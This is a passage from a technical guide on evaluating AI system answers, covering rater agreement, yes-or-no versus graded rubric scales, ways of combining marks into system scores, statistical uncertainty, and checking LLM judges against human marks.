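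*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference of this kind. Five people with different levels of experience, two language models and the original authors used a checklist to judge how fully 17 rheumatology papers reported their methods and results. Overall agreement was 85.0%, with an AC1 of 0.826, and everyone agreed on routine items such as whether the paper stated its objectives. On harder items about methods, junior reviewers seemed more willing to accept the authors' statements, and the senior reviewer was stricter. There was only one senior reviewer, so this may reflect one person's habits. More careful reading by the juniors might not have removed the difference, because they may have read the same sentence and applied a lower standard.

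A team can test for this by having raters mark some answers again a few weeks later. If each rater repeats 95% of their own helpfulness marks but the two agree on only 70%, they are each applying a consistent standard, but not the same one. If they repeat only 70% of their own marks, the more likely causes are haste, fatigue or an item too vague to apply consistently. Showing each rater the other's evidence, as in the pilot, also helps distinguish oversights from differences of opinion.

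Training, more time or a second rater can reduce careless errors. If raters disagree about what counts as helpful, the team has to state in the rubric item who is asking the question and which points the answer must include.

Some systems serve several kinds of asker, such as parents, students and journalists. If every parent finds an answer helpful and every student finds it useless, overall agreement will be low, but the marks may be right. Forcing raters to agree would hide which groups the system serves badly. The team can recruit raters from each group and report each group's marks separately.

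## Yes-or-no marks compared with graded scales

Each of the rubric's four items is marked yes or no. The extra levels of a 1-to-5 scale are useful only if the quality being graded comes in degrees and raters use the levels consistently. If both are true, the scale could record more than a yes-or-no mark for the same reading time.

### The case for each kind of scale

Raters using a five-point scale need to agree on what a 3 means. One rater may start at 5 and take off a point for each fault, while another treats 3 as the mark for ordinary work. Written descriptions of the levels help, but they often combine several qualities. Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, had experts score peer reviews that language models had written about machine learning papers. A 2 meant multiple factual errors and almost no constructive feedback, while a 5 required no errors and specific suggestions for improvement,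 so a review with several errors and excellent suggestions fits neither description.

With a yes-or-no item, the rater only has to decide whether the library answer contradicts the source's £5 maximum, not how many points to deduct for the error. This should also save time on bad answers, because the rater can stop at the first contradiction. It saves less time on sound answers, because the rater has to check every claim before marking "no contradiction".

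People also value yes-or-no marks because they can trace a bad score to a particular fault, but this only works if each question is narrow. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) describe a system they built to answer questions about whole novels. They had a language model give each answer one yes-or-no verdict on whether its main point contradicted a reference answer or concerned other events or characters. The researchers could count the wrong answers from these verdicts, but they had to analyse failed answers by hand to learn why they were wrong.

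In the same study, partial answers and even refusals passed, because an answer failed only if it was completely different from the reference. On the novel used for development, the second version of the system failed on 17 of 78 answers and the final version on 17 of 80. These counts can't show whether one version's passing answers were fuller than the other's, but a graded scale could.

Two levels also hide severity, so a maximum charge of £500 gets the same correctness mark as one of £10.

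### The threshold is still a judgement

A yes-or-no item moves subjectivity into the threshold, the point at which a rater switches from "no" to "yes". The word "nothing" in the correctness item fixes that point for everyone, but each rater has to decide how helpful an answer must be to count as "helpful".

Suppose two raters have the same impression of every answer, and the quality they are judging is normally distributed. One rater's threshold for a yes is half a standard deviation below the average, and the other's is half a standard deviation above it. The first says yes to 69% of answers and the second to 31%. They agree on 62% of answers, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.33.

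On a graded scale, a strict rater and a lenient one could give scores that differ by a constant amount and so correlate perfectly. The team could then subtract the difference. It can't do this with yes-or-no marks, because an answer just above the strict rater's threshold and an outstanding one both get a "yes".

Some yes-or-no judgements are also harder than others. Duan and Li asked for six yes-or-no tags on reviews with low scores, and two people independently marked 90 reviews. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 for hostile or unprofessional language but 0.38 for misreading the paper, the tag closest to a contradiction of the source. A likely reason for the gap is that a reader can see hostility in the review itself but has to check the paper to find a misreading. Rarity is a less likely reason, because both faults were uncommon and misreading was the less rare of the two.

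### How many more answers two levels require

Suppose again that quality is normally distributed, and that a rater can measure it without error. If the rater instead marks the better half of the answers "yes" and the worse half "no", the correlation between these marks and the exact measurements is

√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

This is the average distance of a normal variable from its mean, in standard deviations.

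To detect a small difference between two systems, a team needs a number of answers proportional to one over the square of this correlation. For yes-or-no marks, that factor is π/2, or about 1.57, so a team that needs 200 exact measurements would need about 314 yes-or-no marks instead. The next table gives the same calculation for other scales, with levels scored in equal steps.

| Marks | Correlation with exact quality | Answers needed in place of 100 exact measurements |
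|---|---|---|
| Two levels, half the answers in each | 0.80 | 157 |
| Three levels, a third in each | 0.89 | 126 |
| Five levels, a fifth in each | 0.94 | 113 |
| Two levels, 10% in one and 90% in the other | 0.58 | 292 |

A third level recovers more than half of what two levels lose, and two further levels add less. The last row shows that an uneven split loses much more than an even one. If 90% of answers pass a helpfulness item, the item does little to distinguish those answers from one another.

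This calculation applies only to qualities that come in degrees. Where any error at all matters, as in the earlier answer about doses, a strict yes-or-no mark loses no information.

Real raters also make errors. If *R* is the reliability of their graded scores (the share of the variation that isn't error), a team needs 1/*R* times as many answers as it would with exact measurements. If the yes-or-no marks are the same error-prone scores cut at the middle, the team needs 1.57/*R* times as many. That is still 1.57 times as many as with graded scores, so error that affects both scales equally isn't a reason to prefer yes-or-no marks.

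Yes-or-no marks are better than graded scores only if they remove enough error. The reliability of the graded scores has to be less than about 0.64 (1/1.57) times that of the impressions behind the yes-or-no marks. For example, if those impressions have a reliability of 0.80, graded scores are worse only when their own reliability is below about 0.51. That could happen if raters are guessing what the numbers mean.

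### Leniency in the book-question study

In their final evaluation, Sumit and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 10 for 191 answers, all to questions that the system's first version had got wrong. Three readers who knew the books scored each answer separately. A panel of four people from a university English department agreed on a fourth score.

The readers first divided the question into parts and marked each part correct, partly correct, missing or wrong. An answer could score at most 2 + 8 × (parts answered / parts asked), and readers then took off points for errors, vagueness and padding. Even a ten-point scale like this depends on a few thresholds. The library question has two parts, the loan period and lateness. A reader who decides the £10 answer has dealt with lateness starts from 10, while one who decides it hasn't starts from 6.

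Agreement was poor by the usual measures. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.07 when the researchers grouped the scores into eight bands. Fleiss' kappa counts scores in neighbouring bands as full disagreement, so a consistently lenient reader lowers it on almost every answer. The two most lenient readers averaged 7.7, compared with 4.7 for the panel.

The average of the four scores was much more reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.62 if differences in leniency count as error and 0.77 if they don't. Sumit and colleagues conclude that the readers ranked answers alike and differed mainly in how much they deducted.

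Leniency explains only part of the disagreement. Alpha was 0.67 between the panel and the third reader but only 0.28 between the two lenient readers, who should have agreed well if they merely deducted less. One question asked why *Persuasion* dismisses a character called Dick Musgrove so harshly before Captain Wentworth arrives, and the answer explained a different dismissal. The panel and the third reader gave it 1.0, while the lenient readers gave it 6.25 and 7.5. The lenient readers seem to have missed the mistake rather than marked it generously. A narrow item, such as "The answer explains the dismissal that the question asks about", might have made them check.

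The readers gave no yes-or-no marks, but the reliability figures allow a rough estimate of whether such marks would have done better overall. A single score had a reliability of 0.29 with leniency counted as error and 0.46 without it. If a yes-or-no item removed every difference in leniency and changed nothing else, the earlier calculation would put its reliability at 0.64 × 0.46, or about 0.29, the same as the original score. An item with a vague threshold would do worse, since leniency would affect where each reader put the threshold.

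The estimate also assumes that different people score different answers. If every reader scores answers from all the systems, a lenient reader raises each system's average by about the same amount, and the comparison between systems is unaffected. Spreading each reader's work evenly across the systems is therefore a simpler way to handle leniency than giving up the graded scale.

However, leniency still affects a pass rate calculated from graded scores. When the four scores were averaged, 37% of the answers reached at least 7, the lowest score labelled "good" in the rubric. Only 20% did on the panel's scores alone.

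### Merging finer labels into two

Three recent studies had people use five labels and then calculated agreement again after merging the labels into two groups.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied an Italian language model, Minerva-7B, that had accepted false statements in questions. They altered its internal signals and had it answer again. Two people then labelled each of the 25 new answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, worse, or already correct before the change. These five labels were merged into two, "corrected" and everything else.

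Duan and Li's two annotators scored the 90 peer reviews from 1 to 5. These scores were merged into two labels, pass for 4 or above and fail for anything lower.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, had five people read 402 texts that language models had written before giving a final answer. The readers sorted the texts into five kinds, including paraphrases of the question and explicit reasoning. These were merged into two labels, explicit reasoning and everything else.

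| Study | Measure | Five labels | Merged into two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davide and Collovà | Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Duan and Li | Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Duan and Li | Kappa with linear weights | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Lei and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.873 | 0.948 |

The two rows for the peer reviews come from the same marks. Linear weights give less credit than quadratic ones when two scores are close but not equal, so the choice of weights decides which scale looks more reliable. The counts of disagreements are more informative. The two annotators gave different scores to 38 reviews, usually one point apart, but only 14 of these differences changed whether the review passed. A developer who only needs a pass or a fail can ignore the other 24.

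Merging a graded scale into two levels can lower measured agreement even when raters judge as well as before and find two levels no harder to use, because merging discards their agreement about degree. For example, if two raters' impressions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.80, and each marks "yes" for the half of the answers they think better, kappa will be about 0.59.

The other two studies don't test a graded scale, because their five labels are kinds of outcome with no order from low to high. Merging the labels removed disagreements that didn't matter to the main result, such as whether an answer was unchanged or worse.

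Davide and Collovà also ran an earlier round of labelling with one person and one language model, in which kappa was 0.42 with five labels and 0.76 with two. The model used only three of the five labels across fifty judgements, which partly explains the low five-label kappa. In the final round, with two people, merging the five labels into two raised kappa by less, from 0.54 to 0.68. With 25 answers, each of those kappas could be off by almost 0.3 in either direction.

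Some annotators also misread one of the five labels, "no regression". They took it to mean that the answer hadn't got worse, but the researchers meant that it was already correct, so they renamed the label. Every extra level or label is another phrase that raters can misread.

Graded scales can work very well when the steps are concrete. Lei and colleagues also had their readers rate how relevant each text was to its question, from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.919. A 3 meant the text was on topic but offered no support for an answer. A 4 required at least one relevant piece of evidence, comparison, calculation or inference, and a 5 required several connected steps. Choosing between a 3 and a 4 is in effect answering a yes-or-no question with a clear threshold. These texts may also have been easy to sort, since many were either stock phrases or full calculations.

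Merging doesn't guarantee good agreement. In the news study described earlier, agreement on missing information stayed low after the researchers merged three degrees of "missing" into one. The raters in all of these cases also started with more than two options. Someone who can only choose pass or fail may spend more time on a borderline answer than someone who can give it a 3.

### Evidence on the number of response options

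*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of psychometric research in which the number of points on a scale affected both its reliability and how people used it. It also cites studies of people judging computer-generated language, in which continuous or fine-grained scales tended to produce more consistent ratings than coarse or yes-or-no ones. These studies are the most direct human evidence against yes-or-no marks, and they fit the calculation above because qualities such as fluency come in degrees.

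It applies less well to a contradiction, which a rater can point to. The wording of the options can also matter more than their number. In the immigration survey experiments described earlier, four options that named the possible answers gave much better data than five levels of agreement.

Li and colleagues compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models used all three scales to score 150 items, which ranged from the similarity of two sentences to the quality of a chatbot's reply. Agreement between the students' and the models' average scores, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale. The students' averages were about equally reliable on all three, at 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953.

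The 0-to-5 scale was not the best for everything. On chatbot replies, agreement between people and models was highest on the 0-to-10 scale.

The result is weak evidence about how many levels to use. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10. The scales differed in their range of numbers, and none had only two levels. The result supports choosing 0 to 5 over 0 to 10 when a team wants to compare people with model judges, but it doesn't show that either is better than yes-or-no marks.

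### Evidence from model judges

Other comparisons used language models as raters. Models don't get tired and may use scales differently from people, so these results are only indirect evidence about human grading.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced ratings of broad qualities with checklists of yes-or-no questions. One question under fluency was "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" The score was the share of questions that the grading model answered yes. Average agreement among 12 models was 0.45 higher than with graded scales.

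Agreement with people improved too, but unevenly. For summaries, all 12 models' scores correlated better with human ratings under the checklist than under G-Eval, a common method that uses a single rating. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo. For conversational replies, the correlation rose for ten models and fell for two.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Part of the study used InfoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions. Three experts had judged each output twice, once with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and once with yes-or-no answers about each requirement in the instruction. Two model judges then did the same. The table shows each model judge's agreement with the experts as Kendall's tau, which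 measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the outputs.

| How the judge marked | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 5 | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes or no, one question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes or no, all questions together | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Each row compares the judge's marks with experts' marks of the same kind, so the first two rows have different targets. The lower figure for yes-or-no questions may partly reflect the experts' marks. The drop in the last row is easier to explain, because the judges leaned heavily towards yes when they saw all the questions at once. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the two ways of asking in their pilot, so the effect probably depends on the questions and the model. Both of Huynh and colleagues' judges date from 2024, and newer models may not lean the same way.

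The experts' overall ratings and their shares of yes answers ranked the outputs only moderately alike, with a tau of a little over 0.5. Huynh and colleagues point out that the share of yes answers gives every requirement the same weight, while someone giving an overall rating can count one failure far more heavily than another. A checklist score and a rating from 1 to 5 are not interchangeable, even when the same experts give both.

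### Three changes that studies often combine

Researchers who switch from ratings to yes-or-no marks usually also change something else, such as asking narrower questions or having raters judge sentences or clauses instead of the whole text. Either change could affect how much raters agree, even with the same number of rating levels.

| Comparison | Raters | Fewer levels | Narrower questions | Smaller units | Effect on agreement |
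|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LONGEVAL* | People | Yes | No | Yes | Higher |
| *CQA-Eval* | People | No | No | Yes | Higher for correctness, lower for relevance |
| Lee and colleagues | Models | Yes | Yes | No | Higher |
| Huynh and colleagues, instructions | Models against people | Yes | Yes | No | Lower |
| Huynh and colleagues, essays | Models against people | No | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Duan and Li, scores merged afterwards | People | Yes | No | No | Depends on the weights |

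The essay comparison tests the effect of narrower questions alone, because people and models used graded scales throughout. For one essay topic, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on four of five separate qualities, such as ideas and organisation, than on the overall score. For another topic, it agreed less closely on all four. Huynh and colleagues suspect that splitting a rubric helps when the overall rubric is complicated and adds needless work when it is simple.

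*CheckEval* uses fewer levels and narrower questions, and averages many answers into one score. Averaging would make the score more stable even if each question had five levels. *LONGEVAL* also averages, over clauses. The large gains in both are good evidence for breaking a judgement into pieces, but they don't show how many levels each piece should have.

None of these comparisons has people judge the same quality in the same texts, once with two levels and once with more. A team can run that experiment in its pilot:

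1. Take 60 answers and make half of them worse in a known way, for example by deleting one required point.
2. Have two raters mark the first 30 answers with two levels and the last 30 with five, and have two others do the reverse. Each set of 30 should contain 15 worsened answers.
3. For each scale, subtract the average mark of the worsened answers from that of the intact ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the marks within the two groups.

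The scale with the larger result needs fewer answers, in proportion to the square of the ratio between the two results. If five levels give 0.6 and two levels give 0.5, the two-level scale needs (0.6/0.5)², or 1.44, times as many answers. Sixty answers will give only a rough figure, but it will apply to the team's own raters and items. Swapping the scales between pairs of raters prevents a strict pair from making one scale look better.

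### A scale for each quality

The four qualities differ in how naturally they divide into two, so they don't all need the same scale.

| Quality | First mark | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Contradiction or none | Severity of each contradiction |
| Out-of-context content | Present or none | The number of such statements |
| Irrelevant content | Present or none | The share of irrelevant sentences, for long answers |
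| Helpfulness | Each required point present or missing | A short graded scale if there is no list of points |

Correctness has the clearest threshold, so raters should first mark it yes or no. They can then grade the severity of each contradiction they reported, which extends the follow-up question about harm described earlier. This adds little work, because if 20% of 200 answers contain a contradiction, raters only have to grade 40.

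The levels should describe consequences. For the library, three would be enough:

- Harmless: the member's plans and expectations don't change. An example is a founding date of 1912.
- Misleading: the member expects the wrong charge but loses nothing. An example is the £10 maximum.
- Costly: the member loses money. An example is "You can keep a book for 90 days", since a member who believed it would run up the full £5.

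Raters may still disagree about how severe a contradiction is, but they will be judging a sentence they both identified. The team should first measure agreement on whether an answer contains a contradiction, then agreement on severity where both raters found the same contradiction. If only one rater reported a contradiction, there is no second severity mark to compare.

Duan and Li combined the two kinds of mark in the opposite order. Their annotators gave an overall score first and added the yes-or-no fault tags only if the score was below 4. A review with a score of 4 could contain minor oversights that no tag would record, so the tags undercount faults. The order also turns one disagreement into several. In the 14 reviews that only one annotator failed, that annotator had to add at least one tag and the other could add none. It is better to ask about every fault in every answer before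 asking for any overall score.

Raters should also begin with a yes-or-no mark for **out-of-context content**. Adding a severity scale would be a mistake, because raters who see only the source can't tell whether an addition is true. They can instead count the added statements they have copied out, which at least distinguishes an answer with one addition from an answer with ten.

A yes-or-no mark is enough for irrelevant content in short answers. In long answers, a strict threshold may give nearly every answer the same mark, and such an uneven split requires a larger sample (see the table of sample sizes). Recording the share of irrelevant sentences shows how the answers differ without asking raters to judge how annoying the padding is.

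Helpfulness comes in degrees, so it loses the most when a rater reduces it to one yes or no. If the rater instead marks each point on a list of required points yes or no, the total works as a graded score. An answer that gives two of three points gets 2 out of 3, and raters don't have to decide what a "2" means. Equal weights are a weakness if one point matters much more than the others, as the InfoBench comparison suggests, so a team may still want to report the essential points separately.

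Without a list, a graded scale is worth trying, as long as each step has a concrete test:

1. The answer doesn't address the question.
2. It addresses the question, but the asker would have to look elsewhere for something they need.
3. It contains everything the asker needs, but they would have to search or reread to find it.
4. It contains everything the asker needs in a form they can use straight away.

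The vague library answer about "a fixed period" and "a set maximum" would get a 2. The answer with the £10 maximum would get a 4, because raters judge helpfulness as if every statement were true. Several raters should mark each answer, and the same people should mark all the systems, so that leniency affects every system equally. The team can later produce a yes-or-no figure by counting only the 4s as helpful, but it can't recover the four levels from yes-or-no marks.

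## Using the marks to score systems and check model judges

If one rater marks two systems' answers to the same 200 questions on four yes-or-no items, the team will have 1,600 marks. Which system ranks first can depend on how the team combines those marks into a result.

### Combining the raters

When three raters mark each answer for contradictions, the team can count a contradiction if all three report one, if at least two do, or if any one does. Suppose 20% of answers contain a contradiction. As in earlier examples, each rater notices 70% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of answers that have none, independently of the others.

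| Rule for counting a contradiction | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| All three raters report one | 7% |
| At least two report one | 16% |
| Any one reports one | 31% |
| Any one reports one and an adjudicator confirms it | 19% |

The last row assumes that the adjudicator is always right. The same answers can produce a rate of 7% or 31% depending on the rule used, so a published rate means little unless the rule is published with it.

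A test can combine marks differently for different decisions. In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer as unhelpful only when all the judges agreed, but averaged the judges' pass rates for grounding. Averaging also suits helpfulness, where raters can differ for good reasons. A majority vote gives the same mark to an answer that two of three raters found helpful and one that all three did, but averaging gives the second answer a higher score.

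### Combining the items

It is safest to report the four items as four separate rates. If someone needs a single score, the simplest is a sum, with one point each for no contradiction, a helpful answer, no irrelevant content and no out-of-context content. A weighted sum gives some items more points than others. A gate gives zero to any answer that contradicts the source, whatever its other marks.

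A sum and a gate can rank two systems in opposite orders. In this invented example, system A misreads the source less often than system B, but its answers are padded and B's are concise. To keep the arithmetic short, every answer is helpful and has no out-of-context content.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no fault | 120 | 142 |
| Irrelevant content only | 40 | 0 |
| Contradiction only | 0 | 58 |
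| Contradiction and irrelevant content | 40 | 0 |
| **Average sum, out of 4** | **3.40** | **3.71** |
| **Average with the gate, out of 4** | **3.00** | **2.84** |

B scores higher on the sum because an answer loses only one point for a contradiction, the same as for a sentence of padding. A ranks first when the gate is applied because 80% of its answers are free of contradictions, compared with 71% of B's. For A to come first in a weighted sum, correctness would need about 4.4 times the weight of each other item.

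*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking any scoring rule by its failure score retention, the largest share of the full score that an answer can get while failing one essential criterion. If correctness is the essential criterion here, an answer that fails it can get up to 75% under the plain sum and nothing under the gate.

Some tests report a strict pass rate, which is the share of answers that meet every criterion. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial search, reports it beside an unweighted and a weighted score, all computed from the same yes-or-no marks. A strict pass differs from a gate on correctness. B has more faultless answers than A, so it would have the higher strict pass rate despite the contradictions in its other answers.

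*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, uses a gate only for an answer's core conclusion and gives partial credit for details. It avoids wider gates because they would score one miss the same as twenty. A strict correctness gate here would likewise give zero to an answer with the right loan period and charges if it wrongly said that the town founded the library in 1912. Longer answers would also fail the gate more often. The tolerant mark described earlier is a better gate because it fails an answer only if a contradiction would mislead the asker.

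### Weights estimated from overall ratings

Weights can be estimated from human ratings instead of guessed. *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,200 answers to 300 questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question had two answers from forum users and two from ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers rated each answer overall and on factuality, both from 0 to 3. They also rated its amount of information and its formality from −1 to 1, where 0 was ideal.

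A regression then predicted the overall rating from the distance between each score and its ideal:

Overall = 3 − 2.048 × (3 − factuality)/3 − 0.739 × |information| − 0.335 × |formality|

The equation printed in the paper swaps the symbols for factuality and formality, so this version follows the scales that the paper describes. On answers not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.85.

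| Answer | Predicted overall rating |
|---|---|
| Ideal in every respect | 3.00 |
| Factuality of 2, otherwise ideal | 2.32 |
| Accurate, with too little information | 2.26 |
| Accurate, with too little information and too casual | 1.93 |
| Wholly inaccurate, otherwise ideal | 0.95 |

The formula weights factuality almost three times as heavily as information and about six times as heavily as formality. But a wholly inaccurate answer that is otherwise ideal still gets nearly a third of the full rating, and a slightly inaccurate answer scores a little higher than an accurate one that says too little. System B would still win the invented comparison if correctness counted 2.8 times as much as each other item.

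These weights describe what a group of crowdworkers liked in answers from 2023. The crowdworkers used web pages to judge whether an answer was true, and did not check whether it agreed with one supplied source. A hospital has no reason to adopt their view of how much a factual error matters.

The exact weights also made little difference to automatic scoring. Kamoda and colleagues had language models rate the three qualities and compared the weighted score with a plain average. The plain average raised the correlation with people's overall ratings by 0.01 for GPT-4 and lowered it by 0.01 for a version of Llama 2 trained on the task. On two older collections of human preferences, the plain average picked the preferred answer 3 to 5 percentage points less often than the weighted score.

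Other tests found that reweighting rarely changes a ranking. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which grades AI systems on investment banking tasks, no model moved more than one place under any alternative weighting. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the yes-or-no judgements fixed and found no consistent gain from weighting them. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a test of AI research reports, leaving criteria out had a larger effect than reweighting them. The test has two groups of criteria, called "consensus" and "differentiating". Claude came first under every weighting that included both groups and when only the differentiating criteria counted, but GLM came first when only the consensus criteria counted.

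This is likely because weaker systems tend to do worse on most criteria, so changing the weights doesn't change the order. Weights matter when two systems have opposite faults, as A and B do. A team should therefore choose its rule before it sees any results, and publish how many answers had each combination of faults so that readers can apply another rule.

### The uncertainty of one rate

Suppose raters agree with the correctness item for 160 of system A's 200 answers, or 80%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* from *n* answers is

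*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 80% on 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 percentage points either way, or roughly 74% to 86%. Halving its width takes four times as many answers. The interval accounts for chance in which questions the team picked, but not for contradictions the raters missed.

This formula works badly for small samples and rare faults. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. If 4 of 200 answers contain out-of-context content, the formula gives an interval from 0.1% to 3.9%. If none do, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, gives 0.8% to 5.0% for 4 in 200 and 0% to 1.9% for 0 in 200.

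### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Some questions are hard for every system, so the team should compare A and B question by question. Suppose their correctness marks fall like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 128 | 32 |
| **A fails** | 14 | 26 |

A passes 80% of the time and B 71%, a difference of 9 points. McNemar's test uses only the 46 questions on which one system passed and the other failed. A passed 32 of these and B passed 14. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 1.1% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.01.

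The 95% interval for the difference extends about 6.5 points either way, so A's true lead could be from 2.5 to 15.5 points. A team that treated the marks as two unrelated samples would get an interval of 8.4 points either way and a p-value of about 0.04, and would need about 330 answers per system to match the precision of the paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it increases statistical power without requiring more data.

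The same idea works for scores with more than two values, such as the gated sum. The team subtracts B's score from A's on each question and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √*n* to get the standard error. For three or more systems, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this to repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether any of them differ.

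**Several answers to one question.** If the 200 answers are four answers from one system to each of 50 questions, they carry less information than answers to 200 different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. If marks on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers count as about 80 independent ones, and the interval around 80% widens from 5.5 points either way to 8.8. If the four answers to a question always got the same mark, the 200 would count as only 50, and the interval would be 11 points either way.

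Asking several questions about one source causes the same problem, because a confusing page can worsen all the answers based on it. The simplest fix is to average the marks within each question or source and analyse the averages. With only a few sources, even clustered standard errors are unreliable, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* suggests a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

If you test four items at once and the two systems don't differ on any of them, four independent tests still have a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125, which the 32-to-14 split just meets.

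The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. With p-values of 0.011, 0.020, 0.30 and 0.60, the simple correction finds one significant difference and Benjamini-Hochberg finds two. The team can avoid much of the problem by choosing one item in advance as the main comparison.

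### Checking a model judge item by item

Human marks can also show whether a model judge is good enough to mark thousands of further answers. The team runs the judge on answers that people have already marked and compares the two sets of marks item by item. A judge that spots contradictions well may still be poor at recognising irrelevant content, and a single figure for all four items would not show this.

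Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes, so the team needs two other figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of answers with the fault that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of answers without the fault that the judge passes.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 for contradictions. If 200 of 1,000 answers contain one, its marks would look like this on average:

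| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **No contradiction** | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 30% of answers, but the true rate is 20%. It classifies 86% of answers correctly, but 40% of its flags are false.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

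True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. (Lee and colleagues count "correct" as the positive verdict, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here, and the other way round.)

An uncorrected judge also understates improvements. If a new version of the system cut contradictions from 20% to 10%, this judge's figure would fall only from 30% to 22.5%. With no contradictions, its figure would still be 15%.

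### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

A corrected rate is uncertain because the judge marked a limited number of answers and because people checked only some of them. Suppose the judge marks 2,000 answers, and people check a random 200 of them and find a contradiction in 40. Lee and colleagues' method gives a corrected rate of 20%, with an interval of about 7 points either way. The 200 human marks alone would give an interval of 5.5 points either way, so in this case adding the judge's marks makes the estimate less precise.

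Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human marks used directly. With unlimited judged answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% if half the answers have the fault. Their formula implies thresholds of about 89% if a fifth do, and 96% if one in twenty does. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test, AlpacaEval.

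A safer method starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people found contradictions in 18% of the checked answers, and the judge flagged 28% of those same checked answers but 30% of all answers. The team adds the 2-point difference to the human figure and reports 20%. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the adjustment when the judge is poor, so the estimate stays closer to the human figure. This only works if the checked answers are a random sample of the ones being scored.

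Rare faults make sensitivity hard to measure. If people check 200 answers and 5% contain a contradiction, they will find about ten. A judge that catches nine of them has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%. The team can add answers with known faults, as long as those faults are about as hard to spot as real ones. Picking extra answers because the judge flagged them would leave out the faults it missed and make its sensitivity look too high.

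### The check in the warmth study

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and compared their answers with those of the original models. GPT-4o judged each answer correct or incorrect against known right and wrong answers, and the researchers checked this judge on a sizeable sample. On average, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points.

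To check the judge, two of the researchers marked 235 of the answers by the same criteria.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 95.7% | 0.917 |
| GPT-4o and the first person | 90.2% | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o and the second person | 86.0% | 0.733 |

The researchers summarise these results with an average kappa of 0.821, but that average includes the agreement between the two people. The judge's own average is 0.77.

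The percentages also show that the two people disagreed on 10 answers, and that GPT-4o agreed with the first person on all 10. GPT-4o disagreed with both people on another 23 answers, about one in ten of those on which the people agreed. A second check, on whether models had gone along with harmful requests, gave similar results, with judge-human kappas of 0.823 and 0.804.

This is good agreement for a judge, but Ibrahim and colleagues report neither sensitivity nor specificity, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o was too strict or too lenient. If its error rates were the same on warm and original answers, the true effect of warmth would be larger than 7.4 points, because equal error rates shrink a difference. If it was harsher on warm answers, some of the measured effect could come from the judge. The sample included answers from both kinds of model, so reporting error rates separately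 for each would have helped show which was the case.

### Fitting a model's answers to individual raters

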